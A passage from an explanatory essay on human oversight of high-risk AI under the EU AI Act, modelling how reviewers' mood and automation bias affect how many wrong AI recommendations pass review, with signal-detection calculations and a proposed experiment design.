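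Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The European Commission's *Article 14* page lists what overseers must be able to do, including understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, override that output and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware of the possible tendency" to rely on its output too readily, which the Act calls automation bias. The article mentions tools for interpreting output, but it doesn't require an explanation with each recommendation or specify what share of errors overseers must catch.

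Article 86 creates a right to an explanation, but only for the person affected by a decision. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, someone who believes a significant decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask the deployer to explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. If the bakery's owner were covered, she could ask the bank why it refused her loan, but only after Ines had decided. The Act's high-risk list covers credit checks on individuals, so both articles would apply more clearly if the owner borrowed in her own name than if the business did.

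Article 14 doesn't apply yet. The amending regulation on EUR-Lex postponed it to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already in use by the relevant date generally have to comply only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

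Article 86 still applies from August 2026, the Act's general application date, which the amendment left unchanged according to FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). But the right depends on rules for classifying systems as high-risk that don't apply until December 2027, so it may have little effect before then.

None of this guarantees that oversight works. The EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025) counts oversight as effective only if it has a "tangible, positive impact on outcomes", and *Keeping an Eye on AI* judges it by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. If an officer understands automation bias but accepts the same wrong refusals as before, their oversight would fail both tests. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address the design and context that cause overreliance. An officer's mood is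 part of that context, and the AI's provider has little control over it.

### A worked example

The figures in this example are an illustration, not measurements. Suppose a team reviews 1,000 AI recommendations, of which 150 are wrong. Reviewers follow wrong advice 35% of the time when they read carefully and 60% of the time when they skim. If q is the share of cases that get a careful reading, then

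$$\text{errors passed} = 150 \times [0.35\,q + 0.60\,(1-q)]$$

If reviewers read half of the cases carefully, about 71 errors pass.

This calculation converts a mood effect into a change in q by assuming that reviewers' inclination to read carefully follows a bell curve, and that they read carefully whenever it exceeds a threshold. At first, half of the curve lies above the threshold. A mood that lowers the curve by 0.2 standard deviations leaves 42% above it, and about 74 errors pass. A lasting difference of 0.8 standard deviations between two teams would leave 21% of the lower team's curve above it, and about 82 errors would pass.

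The figure of 0.2 is slightly more than the average effect in the large replications on mood and life satisfaction, but we have no equally good estimate of mood's effect on scrutiny. The figure of 0.8 is also uncertain. It is close to the gap in accuracy between the most and least experienced radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, which was about 0.74 standard deviations on a bell curve when the AI was wrong. But that gap doesn't measure how carefully people read, and questionnaires about thinking habits have predicted much smaller differences.

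The bank would struggle to notice the three extra errors caused by mood, because the number of errors passed would typically vary by about six from one batch of 1,000 cases to the next even if mood stayed the same. There would also be three extra errors only if the whole team were in the wrong mood for all 1,000 cases. If half of the cases fell in periods when mood had the opposite effect, the average number of errors passed would return to 71.

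The result depends on the assumptions, so each row of the table uses different ones. The second row uses an everyday difference in mood, which is smaller than the change experiments usually induce, so its effect is proportionally smaller than 0.2, the assumed effect of a typical mood induction.

| Assumptions | Errors passed normally | Errors passed in the wrong mood | Extra errors |
|---|---|---|---|
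| Original example | 71 | 74 | 3.0 |
| Everyday mood difference (shift of 0.11) | 71 | 73 | 1.7 |
| Careful reading of 90% of cases at first | 56 | 58 | 1.5 |
| Careful readers follow 10% of wrong advice, skimmers 90% | 75 | 85 | 9.5 |
| Mood shift of 0.8 | 71 | 82 | 10.8 |
| Mood shift of 0.8, and the 10% and 90% rates | 75 | 110 | 34.6 |

Mood would therefore be a serious problem if it had a large effect on scrutiny and scrutiny caught most errors. Scrutiny is most likely to catch most errors in cases like the bakery's. But the forcing versions in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment reduced agreement with wrong advice by only 16 percentage points, so even the 25-point gap between careful readers and skimmers in the original example may be too large.

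If each error meant a missed cancer, three extra errors might be too many, but the hospital would have even more reason to worry about the other 71. If reviewers read every case carefully, about 53 errors would pass instead of 71, a reduction about six times as large as the effect of mood in the original example.

### Willingness to follow and the ability to tell right from wrong

The calculation so far counts only the wrong advice that people follow. A mood that makes reviewers more agreeable also changes how often they follow right advice, and signal detection theory lets us count both. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes using this theory to study how overseers detect bad outputs. *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory* (Locke and Robinson, 2021) proposes using it to study how mood and anxiety disorders bias decisions.

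If H is the rate of following right advice and F the rate of following wrong advice, the earlier formulas for sensitivity (d′) and the criterion (c) can be rearranged as

$$H = \Phi\!\left(\tfrac{d'}{2} - c\right), \qquad F = \Phi\!\left(-\tfrac{d'}{2} - c\right)$$

Here Φ converts a position on the bell curve back into a rate. Greater willingness to follow advice lowers c, and a loss of ability lowers d′.

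Suppose the reviewers in the original example follow 85% of correct advice. The table compares two moods in which they let through the same number of extra errors.

| | Follow wrong advice | Errors passed | Follow right advice | Right recommendations rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual mood | 47.5% | 71 | 85.0% | 128 | 1.10 | −0.49 |
| More willing to follow | 49.5% | 74 | 86.1% | 118 | 1.10 | −0.54 |
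| Less able to tell right from wrong | 49.5% | 74 | 83.8% | 138 | 1.00 | −0.49 |

Reviewers who are more willing to accept recommendations pass three more wrong ones but reject about ten fewer right ones, so their total mistakes fall from 199 to 192. Reviewers who are less able to tell right recommendations from wrong ones make more mistakes of both kinds, 212 in all.

Whether greater willingness does harm depends on what each kind of mistake costs. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives a formula for the best threshold when people check AI work. For a reviewer deciding whether to reject advice, we can write it as

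$$\beta^* = \frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})} \times \frac{K_{\text{reject}}}{K_{\text{follow}}}$$

K_reject is the loss from rejecting right advice instead of following it, and K_follow is the loss from following wrong advice instead of rejecting it. The reviewer should reject the advice when the evidence is more than β* times as likely to appear with wrong advice as with right advice. With 850 right recommendations and 150 wrong ones, β* is 5.7 if the two losses are equal, so the reviewer should reject advice only when there is strong evidence against it. If K_follow is ten times K_reject, β* is 0.57, and the reviewer should reject some advice even when the evidence is slightly more likely to appear with right advice.

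The reviewers' usual threshold in the example would be ideal if following wrong advice were about 3.3 times as bad as rejecting right advice. A mood that makes the reviewers more agreeable does harm if the ratio is higher than that, and a little good if it is lower.

The design of an AI system may shift the criterion, c, more than mood does. In Benk and Miller's word-theme experiment, recommendations alone lowered c by 0.19 and recommendations with explanations apparently lowered it by 0.34, though the paper labels the second result unclearly. The more agreeable mood in the example lowers c by only 0.05. The comparison is rough because c in that experiment measured people's willingness to say a theme was present, not their willingness to follow advice. People who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity but not a different criterion, so training might not prevent such shifts.

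People may also start with so little ability to tell right advice from wrong that mood can't reduce it much. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions. When people disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer 34% of the time when it was right and about 20% of the time when it was wrong, which corresponds to a d′ of only about 0.4. Four of the datasets also included explanations, which had no clear overall effect on people's ability to tell right advice from wrong or on their willingness to follow it.

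### Independent and shared moods

A bank cares about its whole team as well as about Ines and Robert. How far its reviewers' moods cancel out depends on how independent they are. For n reviewers who share the work equally, the typical size of mood's effect on the total is

$$s\,\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}}$$

where s is the effect if everyone's mood moved together and ρ is the correlation between reviewers' moods. Suppose s is three errors per 1,000 cases and the bank has 20 reviewers. If their moods are independent, the typical effect is about 0.7 errors. With a correlation of 0.25 it is 1.6, and if all 20 share the same mood it is the full three. Hiring more reviewers reduces only the independent part.

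The averaging protects the bank's total but not the individual applicant, whose loan may depend on one officer's mood.

Office-wide news, such as an announcement of redundancies, could put many reviewers in the same mood. *Mood fluctuations shift cost–benefit tradeoffs in economic decisions* cites evidence that people are more inclined to buy lottery tickets or invest in the stock market in good weather or after their sports team wins. If everyone in Ines's office supports the same football club, their moods won't be independent the morning after a match. But these findings concern risk-taking and don't show that a win makes people read less carefully.

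Shared moods could also weaken a second check. If two reviewers follow wrong advice at the same average rate, the chance that both follow it in a given case is

$$P(\text{both follow}) = \bar{F}^{\,2} + \operatorname{Cov}(F_1, F_2)$$

where F̄ is that average rate and the covariance measures how far their two rates rise and fall together. With an average rate of 47.5%, independent reviewers would let about 34 of the 150 errors through. A shared mood that moved both rates up or down by two points would add less than a tenth of an error. Shared moods matter here only if their effects are large. If both reviewers followed 30% of wrong advice on good days and 65% on bad days, about 38 errors would pass.

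Article 14 requires two people to separately verify matches from remote biometric identification systems, except in some police, migration and border uses. It doesn't require either of them to form a view before seeing the AI's answer, so the same persuasive output could mislead both.

Berger and colleagues tested a way to keep people's judgements independent of the AI. One person judges the case without seeing the AI's answer, and if that person and the AI disagree, a second person decides. In a simulation using people's unaided answers, this method was 4.45 percentage points more accurate overall than showing people the AI's advice. Mood could still affect how people judge the case, but not how they read an explanation, because they aren't shown one.

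But when the AI was wrong, accuracy was about 12 points lower than with ordinary advice. People often made the same mistake as the AI independently, so nobody had a reason to look again. The method still improved decisions on average because the AI was right 77% of the time. A bank that adopted it to protect its decisions from mood could end up with weaker oversight because its staff would catch fewer of the AI's errors.

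### Why existing experiments can't settle the question

Researchers need about 390 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between them, according to the Wharton School's sample-size guidelines (2021). The Richter experiment on fear, happiness and explanations had groups of 20 and 23, which is enough to reliably detect only differences of about 0.86 standard deviations or more. If the true effect were 0.2, an experiment of that size would detect it about one time in ten, and its estimate would point in the wrong direction about one time in four.

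Showing that mood changes the effect of an explanation is even harder. Researchers would need at least four groups, two for each mood, one with explanations and one without. They would then have to estimate how much the effect of explanations differs between the moods. If that difference is 0.2, they need about 780 people in each group, or more than 3,100 in total.

Many interactions are smaller than the main effects they modify. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) explains that an interaction has twice the standard error of a main effect in the same balanced experiment. If the interaction is also half as large as the main effect, detecting it takes 16 times as many people. Detecting a main effect of 0.2 takes about 790 people in total, so detecting an interaction of 0.1 would take more than 12,500.

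*How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* emphasises that the required sample also depends on the shape of the interaction. If explanations improve judgement by 0.2 in one mood and worsen it by 0.2 in another, the difference is 0.4, and about 200 people per group would be enough. If explanations help by 0.2 in one mood and 0.1 in the other, the difference is only 0.1, and the study needs more than 3,100 people per group. Existing experiments might therefore detect a large reversal, but they provide almost no evidence about whether mood modestly weakens the benefit of explanations.

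### An experiment that could answer the question

A better experiment would vary mood, explanations and the correctness of the advice together. With D as discrimination, the quantity to estimate is

$$(D_{\text{explained}} - D_{\text{unexplained}})_{\text{mood A}} - (D_{\text{explained}} - D_{\text{unexplained}})_{\text{mood B}}$$

A value of zero would mean that explanations help or harm people's judgement equally in both moods. Researchers could run it like this:

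1. **Prepare the cases.** Each case has a known answer and a file with enough evidence to expose bad advice. Some participants receive right advice on a given case and others receive wrong advice, with or without an explanation, so difficult cases don't favour one condition.
2. **Induce different moods in the same people.** Each participant attends four sessions on different days, in random order. They feel elated in one, contented in another, agitated in another and gloomy in another. This separates valence from arousal.
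3. **Collect decisions and signs of scrutiny.** In each session, participants review 40 recommendations, ten of them wrong. The software records whether they open the evidence as well as whether they follow the advice.
4. **Compare the conditions.** The main analysis estimates how mood changes the effect of explanations on discrimination. A second analysis estimates sensitivity and the criterion separately.

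Repeated sessions let researchers compare each person with themselves, so a naturally careful participant won't make one mood look better than another. *Mood fluctuations shift cost–benefit tradeoffs in economic decisions* reports mixed results from comparing groups after a single mood induction, but clearer effects on risk-taking from comparing different mood episodes. The order of the sessions matters because people may change their habits as they get used to the AI. Benk and Miller's participants, for instance, lowered their threshold between training and testing when they received recommendations, with or without explanations, but not when they worked alone.

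The mood inductions would need a pilot study, perhaps one like *How does this make you feel?*, which compared four procedures. Researchers should also ask participants how they feel before each induction, so that they can check whether naturally occurring moods have similar effects to induced ones.

With only ten wrong recommendations per session, some participants will follow all or none of them, which makes d′ infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* describes a standard correction that adds 0.5 to the number of responses and 1 to the number of cases. Someone who follows none of the five wrong recommendations that come with explanations would then count as following 0.5 out of 6, or 8%. Estimates from a single session would still be poor with so few cases, so the analysis should combine all participants' sessions in the same mood.

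Standard sample-size formulas don't fit this design well because most of them don't cover studies in which a sample of people responds to a sample of materials, as Brysbaert and Stevens (2018) point out in *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models*. Adding participants can't make up for having only a few cases, because the result might still depend on quirks of those cases.

Detecting a 5-point change in how much explanations improve discrimination would take at least roughly 67,000 decisions, or about 420 people each completing all four sessions. It would take more people if mood affects individuals very differently. If the whole change came from people following more wrong advice, 7.5 more errors per 1,000 cases would get through in the original example. Detecting a 2-point change, equivalent to three more errors per 1,000 cases, would take about 2,600 people. Researchers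 should therefore decide beforehand how many extra errors would justify changing how an organisation reviews its cases, and plan the study to find or rule out an effect of that size.
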